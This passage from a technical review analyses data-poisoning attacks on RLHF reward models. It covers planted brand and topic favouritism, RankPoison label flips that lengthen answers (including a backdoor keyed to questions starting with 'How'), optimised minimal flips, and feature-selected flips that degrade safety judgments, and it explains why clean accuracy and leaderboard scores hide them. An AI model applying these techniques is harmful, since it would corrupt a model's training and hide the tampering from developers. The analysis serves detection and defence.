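This variation also produced the one irregular clean accuracy in the paper. On HH-RLHF, the six models with a positive tone average 70.6% with a spread of 3.3 points, compared with a spread of 0.4 points for the six with a negative tone. The individual scores aren't published, but six ordinary results are unlikely to vary that much. Five models at about 72% and one at about 64% would produce both the average and the spread. That one model would be eight points lower, far outside sampling error on 2,354 test pairs, and any developer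 who had another model for comparison would notice.

The poison probably did not cause the one low result. The full attack injects twice as many pairs, including all 1,000 of the same kind, and none of its models falls below 71%. The equivalent SHP models and the six negative HH-RLHF models also have normal accuracy. One unstable training run is the likelier cause, though only repeating that run with the same data could confirm this. The average of 70.6% does not indicate a general decline either. With a spread of 3.3 points, the standard error of a six-model average is about 1.3 points, which is more than the 1.2-point gap to 71.8%.

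The smaller reward model, FLAN-T5 Large, scores 1.3 points below the unpoisoned XL model on HH-RLHF and 0.4 points below it on SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues report no unpoisoned model of the smaller size, so the gap could come from the poison, the size or both. They describe the gap as an expected effect of size.

Outside evidence supports them. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* and *SteamSHP-XL* are preference models built on the same two sizes of FLAN-T5 and trained on SHP and the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF. Neither is known to be poisoned, yet the smaller model is 0.75 points less accurate on average. One of the two gaps in the poisoning study is larger than this and the other is smaller. The absolute accuracies are less comparable. Stanford NLP measured 73.1% for the smaller model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, well above the poisoning study's 70.5%, but trained it on both datasets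 and tested it only on pairs that fitted into 500 tokens.

### From the reward model to the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues then put each poisoned policy through three rounds of best-of-n sampling with its poisoned reward model. They counted an attack as successful if mentions in the intended tone became more frequent over the rounds and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked responses by the end. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded by this standard.

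| Target and tone | HH-RLHF: clean accuracy | HH-RLHF: planted response preferred | HH-RLHF: wanted mentions after round 3 | SHP: clean accuracy | SHP: planted response preferred | SHP: wanted mentions after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa, positive | 71.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.9% | 91.1% | 99.7% |
| Antifa, negative | 72.1% | 82.8% | 55.7% | 72.4% | 92.6% | 38.9% |
| Coca Cola, positive | 71.0% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 72.6% | 94.0% | 6.1% |
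| Coca Cola, negative | 72.2% | 71.4% | 11.2% | 72.8% | 87.1% | 2.8% |
| Pfizer, positive | 72.2% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 72.7% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Pfizer, negative | 71.5% | 77.1% | 0.6% | 72.9% | 91.1% | 18.4% |
| Planned Parenthood, positive | 72.8% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative | 71.5% | 91.9% | 75.2% | 71.6% | 80.4% | 1.2% |
| Refugees, positive | 72.0% | 95.4% | 99.7% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 33.9% |
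| Refugees, negative | 72.3% | 72.7% | 1.9% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 16.4% |
| Shell, positive | 72.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% | 73.0% | 88.0% | 93.4% |
| Shell, negative | 71.0% | 86.7% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 91.6% | 3.0% |

Attacks that promoted praise succeeded more often than those that promoted criticism (11 of 12 versus 7 of 12). Successful positive attacks can also work very fast. Favourable mentions of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF rose from 7.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 55.5%, 97.4% and 99.9% in the three rounds.

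The negative figures on HH-RLHF are also the least reliable, because PaLM 2 judged the tone of each mention and a manual check found it correct for only 80% of that group. The negative Coca Cola attack on HH-RLHF, at 11.2%, barely counts as a success.

Baumgärtner and colleagues report that an attack reaches the policy only if the reward model prefers the planted response to the originally preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. The only exception is the same Coca Cola attack, which reached the policy at 71.4%. Some such threshold is plausible under best-of-n sampling, because a planted response has to beat 31 other candidates. If it beat each of them independently with a probability of 82.8%, it would come first only 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% at a probability of 95%. Real comparisons aren't independent, since the planted response has the same score in all of them, so its true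 chances are better. Even so, a modest advantage over one candidate can leave it with little chance of beating all 31.

The 82.8% figure is only a rough threshold, because it is the lowest rate among the successful attacks, leaving out the exception, and only three failed attacks fall below it. Reaching it also did not guarantee success, since three of the 20 reward models at or above it belonged to attacks that failed, including the one for positive Coca Cola mentions on SHP, at 94.0%.

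How often the policy initially mentions the target seems to matter at least as much, since best-of-n sampling, like PPO, can only reinforce what the policy already writes. The attack succeeded in all 12 combinations where wanted mentions exceeded 5.3% after the initial fine-tuning, and in six of the other 12. The four combinations below the 82.8% threshold all started with few wanted mentions (0.3% to 2.7%), so it's hard to tell whether they failed because the reward model was weak or because the policy rarely mentioned the target.

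Policies can end up very different even when positive mentions start out equally rare and the reward models prefer planted responses equally often. Positive mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF and of Coca Cola on SHP started at 3.1% and 3.2%, and the two reward models preferred planted responses 95.4% and 94.0% of the time. After three rounds, the rates of positive mentions were 99.7% and 6.1%. How strongly the reward models preferred the planted responses might explain the difference, but neither accuracy figure measures this.

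*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) later found a similar gap with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiment, 10% of the pairs favoured responses negative about AI. The trained models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

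*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports that, in a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, an attacker may need to add a large set of preference pairs to mislead training. Promoting one brand evidently takes fewer, at least when the attacker's text also gets into the fine-tuning data.

### Why clean accuracy can't tell success from failure

On HH-RLHF, the reward models behind the two failed attacks have clean accuracies of 71.5% and 72.3%, within the 71.0% to 72.8% range of the ten behind successful attacks. On SHP, the models from failed attacks average about 0.4 points lower than those from successful ones, mostly because of the Planned Parenthood model's low accuracy. A developer who treated low clean accuracy as a sign of poisoning would therefore have suspected a model whose attack failed.

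Clean accuracy isn't clearly correlated with the strength of the planted preference either. Across the twelve HH-RLHF models, the correlation is −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

The main reason is that q, the share of test pairs that involve the attacker's target, is close to zero here, as it is for a secret trigger. Responses to people who ask for help with a caffeine habit or wrinkles seldom mention Coca-Cola.

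Preference data for other models seem to mention equally few brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, searched 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open language model, for requests for advice in 26 product categories. The brand that language models typically end up picking was the first one named in three chosen responses and one rejected response.

The attack's success also depends partly on factors outside the reward model. Tests of the reward model alone, on clean or poisoned pairs, cannot measure how often the fine-tuned policy mentions Shell.

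Brand names are rare in ordinary data, so counting them may be an easier check for poisoning. Every injected pair contains the target's name at least once, so about one pair in 23 of the poisoned HH-RLHF data would mention Coca Cola, mostly in conversations that have nothing to do with drinks. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that the planted responses would be hard to filter out because they closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning, which is true when each response is examined on its own. Name counts would be less informative for a word like "refugees", and an attacker could spread the poison over several related names.

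Tests of the finished policy for favouritism are harder to interpret. Parikh gave three open models a choice between the best-known brand in a category and the one that language models tend to recommend. DPO raised the rate at which they chose the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no examples to learn this from. A policy that favours one brand of running shoe may therefore have learned to do so without any poisoned data.

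All six successful positive attacks on HH-RLHF produce policies that mention the target in practically every response, relevant or not. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that this is over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts. Without that limit, a developer could miss the attack when checking the reward model's accuracy but find it by reading ten responses.

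### Letting an unpoisoned reward model choose

In a final test, Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to rank the poisoned policies' responses. After the initial fine-tuning and the first round of best-of-n sampling, few of the top-ranked responses named the target, even though the policy had written some that did and the poisoned reward model favoured them. Many of the top-ranked responses named the target only when most of the available responses did.

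On HH-RLHF, the unpoisoned reward model has a clean accuracy of 71.8% and the poisoned models average the same, but they choose different responses from the same pool. If a developer has two reward models from independent sources, comparing their choices would be a much more sensitive test for poisoning than comparing their accuracies.

The experiment probably understates how much protection an unpoisoned reward model gives. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't train the policy on the unpoisoned model's choices, so the later pools were already full of mentions that the poisoned reward model had encouraged. If they had used the unpoisoned model from the start, those mentions might never have built up.

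Their explanation for the result, that the unpoisoned reward model isn't sensitive to the planted text, fits only one of the datasets. The model scored the planted response above the original 22.2% of the time on HH-RLHF, but 64.7% of the time on SHP. Some of the protection on SHP may come from the 31 competing candidates.

The proposed defence is to take the reward model's training data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data, so that an attacker would have to poison both. Poisoning the fine-tuning data alone was much less effective. Before the first best-of-n round, the rate of mentions the attacker wanted was below 10% in 16 of the 24 combinations, and the highest rate was 31.1%, for praise of Shell on SHP.

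## Label flips that make a reward model prefer longer answers

Nearly every preference pair in a developer's test set has a longer and a shorter response, so a planted preference for length could change how the reward model ranks almost any pair. It should therefore be harder to hide than favouritism for a brand such as Coca Cola, which the test set rarely mentions. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested RankPoison, an attack that plants a preference for length.

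The attacker is an annotator who wants the policy to give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token (a word or word fragment). The annotator can only flip labels, so the data contain no invented text or odd word like SUDO that a developer might notice.

Wang and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained on the harmlessness labels alone, so clean accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the safer response higher. They started both the reward model and the policy from LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples, and trained the policy with PPO.

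### How RankPoison chooses the labels

RankPoison starts with the pairs whose rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because flipping any other pair would teach the reward model to prefer short answers. A quality filter then uses an unpoisoned reward model to estimate how much each flip would disturb training. If the chosen response scores m points above the rejected one, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) with the honest label and log(1 + exp(m)) with the flipped label, so the flip raises the loss by exactly m. The filter keeps the pairs with the smallest score gaps in either direction, up to 25% of the training data. From these, RankPoison flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, until it has flipped 5% of the training data.

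The filter is meant to protect clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues reason that a large drop in ordinary performance would give the attack away. They designed RankPoison to keep that drop small, so a small drop is unsurprising.

The filter is cruder than it could be because it ignores the sign of the gap. When the unpoisoned model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, a flip would make the label match the model's ranking and would probably reduce accuracy only a little. The filter discards these pairs along with the pairs whose flips would damage accuracy.

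RankPoison also requires more access than an ordinary annotator has. To pick the best 5% of labels to flip, an attacker has to compare pairs across the whole dataset, most of which other people would have labelled. The filter also needs an unpoisoned reward model, which Wang and colleagues concede is hard to obtain in practice.

### Accuracy and harm

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an unpoisoned model and a model with "random flips". The random attack also flips 5% of the labels, again in pairs where the rejected response is longer, but it skips the filter and ignores the size of the length difference.

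| | Unpoisoned | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
| Test pairs on which the longer response scores higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the unpoisoned policy's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |
| Average score from the unpoisoned reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |

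RankPoison makes the reward model nearly indifferent to length, rather than giving it an outright preference for long responses. The unpoisoned model favoured the shorter response in 58% of pairs. This shift was enough to lengthen the policy's answers by 36% on average. In one example, both the clean and poisoned policies refuse to explain how to hotwire a car, but the poisoned one repeats several times that it is illegal.

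The harm figures come from Beaver-Dam-7B, a moderation model that rates each answer in 14 categories of harm. Wang and colleagues count an answer as harmful if its highest rating exceeds 0.5.

The reward model trained with random flips has a clean accuracy only 0.06 points below the unpoisoned one, yet its policy gives harmful answers nearly twice as often as the unpoisoned policy. RankPoison's reward model is a point less accurate than the random-flip model, but its policy is less harmful, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that leads to more harmful answers. Length doesn't explain the difference in harm, since RankPoison's answers are longer and so give the moderation model more text to flag.

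Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model and with the harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF. PPO runs vary too, so one policy per attack would be weak evidence without these repeats.

| Setting | Attack | Clean accuracy | Longer answers | Harmful answers | Score from the unpoisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | None | 70.15% | – | 4.71% | 1.56 |
| LLaMA-13B | Random flips | 69.69% | 64.92% | 12.11% | 1.03 |
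| LLaMA-13B | RankPoison | 68.94% | 73.69% | 5.37% | 1.71 |
| HH-RLHF | None | 60.17% | – | 20.75% | 1.76 |
| HH-RLHF | Random flips | 60.25% | 42.74% | 27.81% | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF | RankPoison | 60.87% | 69.11% | 20.42% | 2.22 |

Random flips raised the share of harmful answers by six to seven points in all three settings and changed the reward model's clean accuracy by at most half a point. On HH-RLHF, they failed to make answers much longer, with the average rising only from 42.3 to 42.5 tokens, but the policy still became more harmful and the reward model's accuracy rose slightly.

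The HH-RLHF accuracies need some caution because the unpoisoned model here was already close to guessing, so it had less accuracy to lose. Rando and Tramèr reached 73.1% on the same kind of pairs with a model of similar size, 13 points more than this unpoisoned model.

The damage may come from smaller score gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose annotators would call one response in a pair safer 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits those labels scores it 2.9 points higher than the other. If an attacker flips a tenth of the labels on pairs like this one, the share falls to 86% and the gap to 1.8 points. The model still ranks every such pair correctly, but the harmful response now carries a much smaller penalty in PPO training. If half of all pairs have a longer rejected response, random flips also hit about one in ten of those pairs. RankPoison's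 filter leaves pairs with large gaps alone. This would explain the results, but it is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't report score gaps.

Scoring the policy's answers with an unpoisoned reward model was more informative than measuring clean accuracy. The average score fell after random flips in all three settings, but it didn't help detect RankPoison. Policies poisoned with RankPoison scored higher than the unpoisoned ones every time, even where their answers were somewhat more harmful.

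Other checks on the LLaMA-7B policy would have missed RankPoison too. The poisoned policy's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was 5.80, compared with 5.81 for the unpoisoned policy. GPT-4 rated the poisoned policy's answers more helpful than the unpoisoned policy's on 17.8% of prompts and less helpful on 11.6%, with ties on the rest. The simplest way to notice the attack is to measure answer length, if the developer knows how long the answers should be.

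### Gains that offset the losses

RankPoison moved the share of pairs on which the longer response wins by 8.65 points, but clean accuracy fell by only 0.97. Together these two figures reveal where the verdicts changed. When a verdict switches to the longer response, it becomes correct if that response is the safer one and wrong if it isn't. Let g be the share of test pairs on which the model gained a correct verdict and l the share on which it lost one, both net of any switches the other way. If few pairs have responses of equal length, then

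g + l = 8.65 and l − g = 0.97

so g is 3.84 points and l is 4.81. Almost half of the changed verdicts became correct.

The same calculation works for random flips and for a version of RankPoison that Wang and colleagues ran without the quality filter.

| Attack on 5% of pairs | Correct verdicts gained | Correct verdicts lost | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 69.86% |
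| RankPoison | 3.8 points | 4.8 points | 68.95% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 3.0 points | 7.2 points | 65.76% |

RankPoison can affect nearly all test pairs, whereas a secret trigger or a rare brand name affects almost none. Clean accuracy still barely changes under RankPoison because accuracy gains on some pairs nearly offset losses on others.

The filter makes the offsetting possible by limiting the flips to pairs that the unpoisoned model scores almost equally. The reward model can then learn to use length as a tiebreaker, which is right about as often as it is wrong on such pairs. Without the filter, RankPoison flips the pairs with the greatest difference in length, including those where the shorter response is clearly safer, and the reward model learns to favor length over safety.

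Removing the filter also made the attack stronger. The average answer grew to 116 tokens, 84% more than the unpoisoned policy's, and 82.4% of answers were longer. Harmful answers rose to 16.7%, the highest figure for LLaMA-7B. Accuracy therefore has some value as a warning, since the policy with the most harmful answers came from the least accurate reward model. But smaller differences in accuracy can mislead, as random flips leave accuracy higher than RankPoison does and do more harm.

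Wang and colleagues tested only two settings, with the filter on or off. An attacker might be able to use intermediate filter strengths to trade accuracy against answer length more finely.

### Whether the one-point fall is a visible trace

Wang and colleagues don't state how many pairs they tested on, so the sampling error is uncertain. If the two reward models' errors were independent, the test set would need at least about 18,000 pairs for a fall of 0.97 points to exceed two standard errors. If the models differed in correctness on only 10% of the pairs, it would need about 4,200. The number needed is probably closer to 4,200, because models tested on the same pairs usually share many errors, though the gains and losses imply that these two differ on at least 8.65% of the pairs.

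A dataset of 330,000 pairs is easily large enough for a test set of that size. If Wang and colleagues held out a tenth of it, the standard error of the difference would be at most 0.36 points. The fall in accuracy is therefore probably a visible trace of the poisoning rather than sampling error.

Training noise is the larger worry, because the spread that Baumgärtner and colleagues found means two single runs could easily differ by 0.8 points or more without any poison. The 13B model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, 1.21 points, which is some evidence that the fall is real. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose by 0.70 points, but the standard test set has only about 2,300 pairs, so the rise could be sampling error. RankPoison most likely lowers the accuracy of a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by about one point.

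The 4.16-point fall without the filter is much less likely to be noise. It would exceed two standard errors on as few as 1,000 pairs, even with independent errors, and it is several times larger than the usual variation between runs. A 5% poison rate can therefore noticeably lower clean accuracy if the attacker doesn't try to prevent it.

### More poison and longer training

Wang and colleagues also tried poison rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% of the training pairs, with the filter fixed at 25%. At 1%, neither RankPoison nor random flips made more than half of the answers longer. RankPoison needed a rate of at least 3% to do so.

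The 50% threshold is strict because answers of the same length count as failures for the attack. With random flips on HH-RLHF, only 42.7% of answers were longer, even though the average length hardly changed, so an attack that stays below 50% may still have had a small effect.

Above a poison rate of 5%, RankPoison had a weaker effect on answer length. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter. At a rate of 20%, RankPoison has to flip four-fifths of the pairs that can pass the filter, including many whose responses are almost equally long. At every rate, the policies produced with RankPoison gave fewer harmful answers than those produced with random flips.

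The paper plots clean accuracy at each rate but prints a value only for 5%. Readers therefore can't tell how large the change from one rate to the next is compared with sampling error, which matters most at the low rates. The weakening above 5% also makes any trend harder to interpret, because raising the rate there changes the mixture of pairs as well as increasing their number.

After one pass through the data, the poisoned reward model favoured longer responses more strongly than it did after two or three, but the policy trained with it gave the shortest answers. More passes of PPO made the answers longer and less harmful. Wang and colleagues name the mismatch between reward model and policy as a limitation of their study, and leave open whether a more accurate reward model gives a better-aligned policy.

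The attack's effect also depended on the base model. With OPT-6.7B, an older language model from Meta, RankPoison raised the share of pairs on which the longer response wins by only 1.2 points, and the policy's answers grew by 12%. Wang and colleagues call the attack effective on OPT too, but only 50.2% of answers were longer. They report no clean accuracy for OPT. Its unpoisoned policy already gave harmful answers to 41% of prompts.

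### Questions that begin with "How"

In a backdoor version of the attack, the policy is meant to give longer answers only to questions that begin with "How". RankPoison therefore flips only pairs whose prompt contains that word. These pairs make up less than a quarter of the data, so Wang and colleagues tightened the filter from 25% to 10%.

The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one to 70.15% of prompts with the trigger and 54.37% of prompts without it, so the preference for length evidently spread somewhat to prompts without the trigger. Random flips failed: fewer than half of the answers were longer, with or without the trigger. They also again produced more harmful answers than RankPoison.

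An everyday word like "How" is better hidden than SUDO because a search for strange strings would not find it. But it loses some of the protection of a secret trigger because ordinary test sets are full of "How" questions, so every measurement of clean accuracy includes triggered prompts. If the attacker still flips 5% of all pairs, at least a fifth of the "How" pairs have false labels, and a developer who checked accuracy by question type would be more likely to notice than one who checked only the total. Choosing length as the target is the attacker's main protection here, since the model can switch its preference to the longer answer and still be correct.

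### The same reward model from fewer flips

An attacker who has already chosen which labels to flip may be able to get the same result with fewer flips. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) assume an annotator who knows all the data and labels but can't change any text. They calculate the minimum number of flips needed to steer the reward model to a given target.

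The main analysis covers a reward model that converts each response into a fixed list of n numbers, called features, and learns only how to weight them. The labels affect training only through n sums, one for each feature. Each sum adds up, over all pairs, the difference between the two responses' values for that feature, multiplied by the pair's label. Two sets of labels with the same sums produce the same reward model. When there are far more pairs than features, many sets of labels have the same sums, and the attacker can look for the one with the fewest flips.

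If length were the only feature, flipping one pair whose rejected response is 100 tokens longer would change the sum by as much as flipping five pairs with a difference of 20 tokens each, so the attacker would need four fewer flips. RankPoison selects pairs with large differences in length for a similar reason. With thousands of features, the replacement flips have to match every sum at once, which makes it harder to reduce the number of flips.

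Kusaka and colleagues also derive limits on the savings. Let z be the list of label changes in the original attack, and let p be the part of z that affects the sums (in mathematical terms, its projection onto the space that the features span). Then

minimum number of flips ≥ (sum of the squares of p's entries) / (largest entry of p, ignoring signs)

In the example with six pairs, this gives exactly one flip. The upper limit is a blend of p and z and never exceeds the number of flips in the original attack. Both limits treat a label as a probability that the attacker can adjust by any amount, so a real attacker has to round the solution to whole flips. In tests on artificial data, the attacker needed fewer flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Even with one label per pair, rounding could change the reward model by as little as a tenth as much as the attack did.

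They then applied the method to RankPoison, poisoning 5% of the training pairs, and used three language models with 3,072 to 5,120 features.

| Data | Training pairs | Reduction in flips | Remaining poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 before a fifth went to testing | None | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8.2% to 13.4% | 4.3% to 4.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20.0% to 30.4% | 3.5% to 4.0% |

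On HH-RLHF, the largest reduction is from about 8,000 label flips to 5,600. The reductions were largest for the models with the fewest features, as the theory predicts.

The optimized attack was sometimes weaker than the ordinary one. With Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, flipping 30% fewer labels on HH-RLHF cut the increase in answer length from 55% to 27%. With the two Llama models, the effect shrank by about a fifth. On PKU-SafeRLHF, most of the effect remained. Kusaka and colleagues tested the ordinary RankPoison attack only at 5%, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have done as well as the optimized attack at 3.5%.

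Kusaka and colleagues measured answer length, not clean accuracy, and the extended version of their paper adds only plots of each model's answer-length distribution. They trained the policies with DPO, which changes the whole language model, so the assumption of fixed features doesn't hold in these experiments.

The theory predicts that if a smaller set of flips produces the same reward model as a larger one, clean accuracy will also be the same, because the scores on every test pair are identical. The poison rate alone would then not determine how much an attack changes clean accuracy, even for a single target and dataset. Testing this would require training two reward models with fixed features, one on each set of flips.

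## Leaderboard scores when the flipped labels concern safety

RankPoison lowers accuracy only slightly because the longer response is often the better one, so many of the reward model's changed choices become correct. An attack that makes the model prefer harmful responses has no such offset, because every switch from a correct refusal to a harmful response is an error on any safety test.

Public leaderboards include safety tests that someone who poisons a developer's data cannot alter. If the developer instead tests on a held-out part of the poisoned dataset, the test set may also contain false labels. A reward model that has learned the attacker's preference is then marked correct when it agrees with those labels.

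### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 compute a score

Lambert and colleagues built most of RewardBench from pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher.

| Section | Pairs | What the reward model has to tell apart | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
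| Chat | 358 | A good answer and a weaker one | 22% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A right answer and one that looks good but misses the instruction | 22% |
| Safety | 740 | Proper and improper refusals | 22% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty mathematics or code | 22% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Human preferences in four older test sets | 11% |

For Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, the section score is simply the share of pairs won. Reasoning gives mathematics and code equal weight, and Prior Sets gives equal weight to each of the four older sets. The overall score is

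(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

If Safety falls by 20 points and nothing else changes, the overall score falls by only 4.4. The second and fifth models in Lambert and colleagues' ranking of open models are almost that far apart (85.7 and 81.4), so such a gap would not look like a sign of poisoning.

The Safety score averages over two kinds of pairs. In 490 pairs, the right response is a refusal. In the other 250, the right response is to answer a harmless question that contains alarming words. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 66% of the pairs right. Some models strongly favour either refusing or answering. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has a Safety score of 76.3% but gets only 41.6% of the pairs with harmless questions right. UltraRM-13b gets 94.8% of those right, but only 18.0% of the pairs that ask for something dangerous. An attack that makes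 a reward model favour compliance could therefore improve its accuracy on harmless questions while reducing it on pairs that call for a refusal, and the Safety score would understate the damage.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, Malik and colleagues pair each prompt with one right response and three wrong ones, and the model has to score the right one highest. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so a 20-point fall in Safety lowers it by 3.3 points.

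The table below adds the results that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives for Rando and Tramèr's released 7B model with 10% poison.

| Domain | Prompts | What it tests | 7B model with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spotting false statements | 33.5% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Checking constraints such as a forbidden letter | 31.2% |
| Math | 183 | Recognizing the correct solution | 19.1% |
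| Safety | 450 | Refusing and complying in the right places | 71.8% |
| Focus | 495 | Spotting answers that are off the topic | 42.8% |
| Ties | 102 | Treating equally good answers alike | 0.0% |

The plain average of these six figures is 33.1%, but the study reports an overall score of 41.8%. The higher figure matches an average over all prompts, which gives Safety, the model's best domain, 24% of the weight instead of 17%. The choice of average changes this model's score by almost nine points, so it matters when comparing a reward model with the leaderboard.

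### What a RewardBench 2 score predicts

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with the models' RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). None of the seven tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so this correlation is weak evidence about the effects of a low Safety score.

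The score is a much weaker guide to PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify the poor ones. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had similar training prompts. Without that match, even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with poorer results after RLHF.

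A poisoned reward model that loses three or four points overall might do noticeably worse in best-of-n sampling but no worse in PPO, at least on ordinary tasks. The score for the section the attack targets is more informative than the total.

### Safety labels flipped on purpose

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a reward model's judgment of safety while leaving the rest of the model intact. Their two measures, Safety and Chat, come from the original RewardBench. (Wei Shi, the first author, is not the Jiawen Shi who led *BadGPT*.)

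The study built reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and trained them on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. It then trained new models with 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels flipped, or roughly 510 to 5,100 pairs. The attack has no trigger, so the fall in the Safety score measures its success.

Shi and colleagues chose the pairs to flip in three ways. The first, which gives the paper its name, uses a sparse autoencoder. Of its 16,384 features, they kept 32 that differed strongly between chosen and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as clearly about safety. They flipped the pairs in which these features most favoured the chosen response, after adjusting for length. The second method selects pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward scores, presumably starting with the widest.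 The third picks pairs at random.

Safety score on RewardBench:

| Model | Pairs chosen by | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Features | 92.30% | 83.11% | 79.73% | 78.11% | 71.76% |
| 1B | Reward | 92.30% | 89.86% | 86.08% | 82.03% | 77.70% |
| 1B | Random | 92.30% | 93.24% | 91.89% | 92.03% | 92.84% |
| 3B | Features | 94.86% | 86.89% | 84.19% | 82.16% | 75.14% |
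| 3B | Reward | 94.86% | 93.24% | 92.97% | 87.84% | 81.08% |
| 3B | Random | 94.86% | 94.73% | 94.46% | 93.92% | 93.92% |

Chat score on RewardBench:

| Model | Pairs chosen by | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Features | 89.39% | 89.11% | 89.11% | 87.71% | 91.34% |
| 1B | Reward | 89.39% | 88.83% | 79.61% | 63.69% | 57.54% |
| 1B | Random | 89.39% | 91.90% | 89.94% | 88.27% | 84.08% |
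| 3B | Features | 89.11% | 90.78% | 91.06% | 90.78% | 90.50% |
| 3B | Reward | 89.11% | 86.59% | 81.56% | 69.27% | 54.47% |
| 3B | Random | 89.11% | 90.22% | 91.90% | 89.11% | 84.64% |

When Shi and colleagues use features to choose the pairs, the Safety score falls clearly at 0.5%. This is the lowest rate they tested, so the fall may begin below it. The score drops 9.2 points in the smaller model and 8.0 in the larger, each more than five times the standard error of the difference (about 1.7 and 1.5 points). Chat never falls clearly with this method. Its largest drop, 1.7 points in the 1B model at 2.5%, is within sampling error.

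With reward-based selection, the Safety score first falls clearly at 1% flipped labels in the 1B model and at 2.5% in the 3B model. Random flips never lower it by more than a point.

There is again only one standard unpoisoned model of each size, but a separate experiment in this study gives an estimate of how much Safety scores vary without poisoning. Shi and colleagues deleted between 2% and 10% of the pairs at random, without flipping any, and trained ten more models on the rest. These models' Safety scores range from 91.2% to 93.0% at the 1B size and from 94.1% to 94.7% at the 3B size. The feature-based attack lowers Safety far below these ranges, so training noise can't account for the drop.

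The 0.5% figure depends on choosing the right features. Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the 1B model in twelve variations, such as using another layer, fewer features or an autoencoder without extra training on safety data. At 0.5%, nine of the twelve lowered the Safety score by more than two standard errors, and the other three lowered it by 1.2 to 2.7 points. At 2.5%, all twelve lowered it by at least seven points.

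### Why the trace appears here

The benchmark's Safety section tests the same judgment that the attack targeted. In the dilution formula, q is therefore close to 1 for this section, whereas it is close to zero when an attack depends on a secret word or a brand name. Little or nothing dilutes the damage, so each clear-cut refusal pair that the model gets wrong counts fully against its score.

Which pairs are flipped matters as much. Five hundred random flips are spread over every kind of pair, and correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Wu found that one small reward model was still more than 61% accurate after 30% of its labels were randomly swapped. The feature-based attack concentrates its flips on the pairs that teach refusal most clearly, so false labels can make up a large share of the evidence on the kinds of cases that RewardBench tests.

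A developer who looked only at the overall score would see a much smaller drop. If the other sections kept their scores, the 1B model's losses in Safety would lower its RewardBench total by 2.0 points at a poison rate of 0.5% and by 4.6 points at 5%. These are estimates, because Shi and colleagues don't report the total or the scores for the other three sections.

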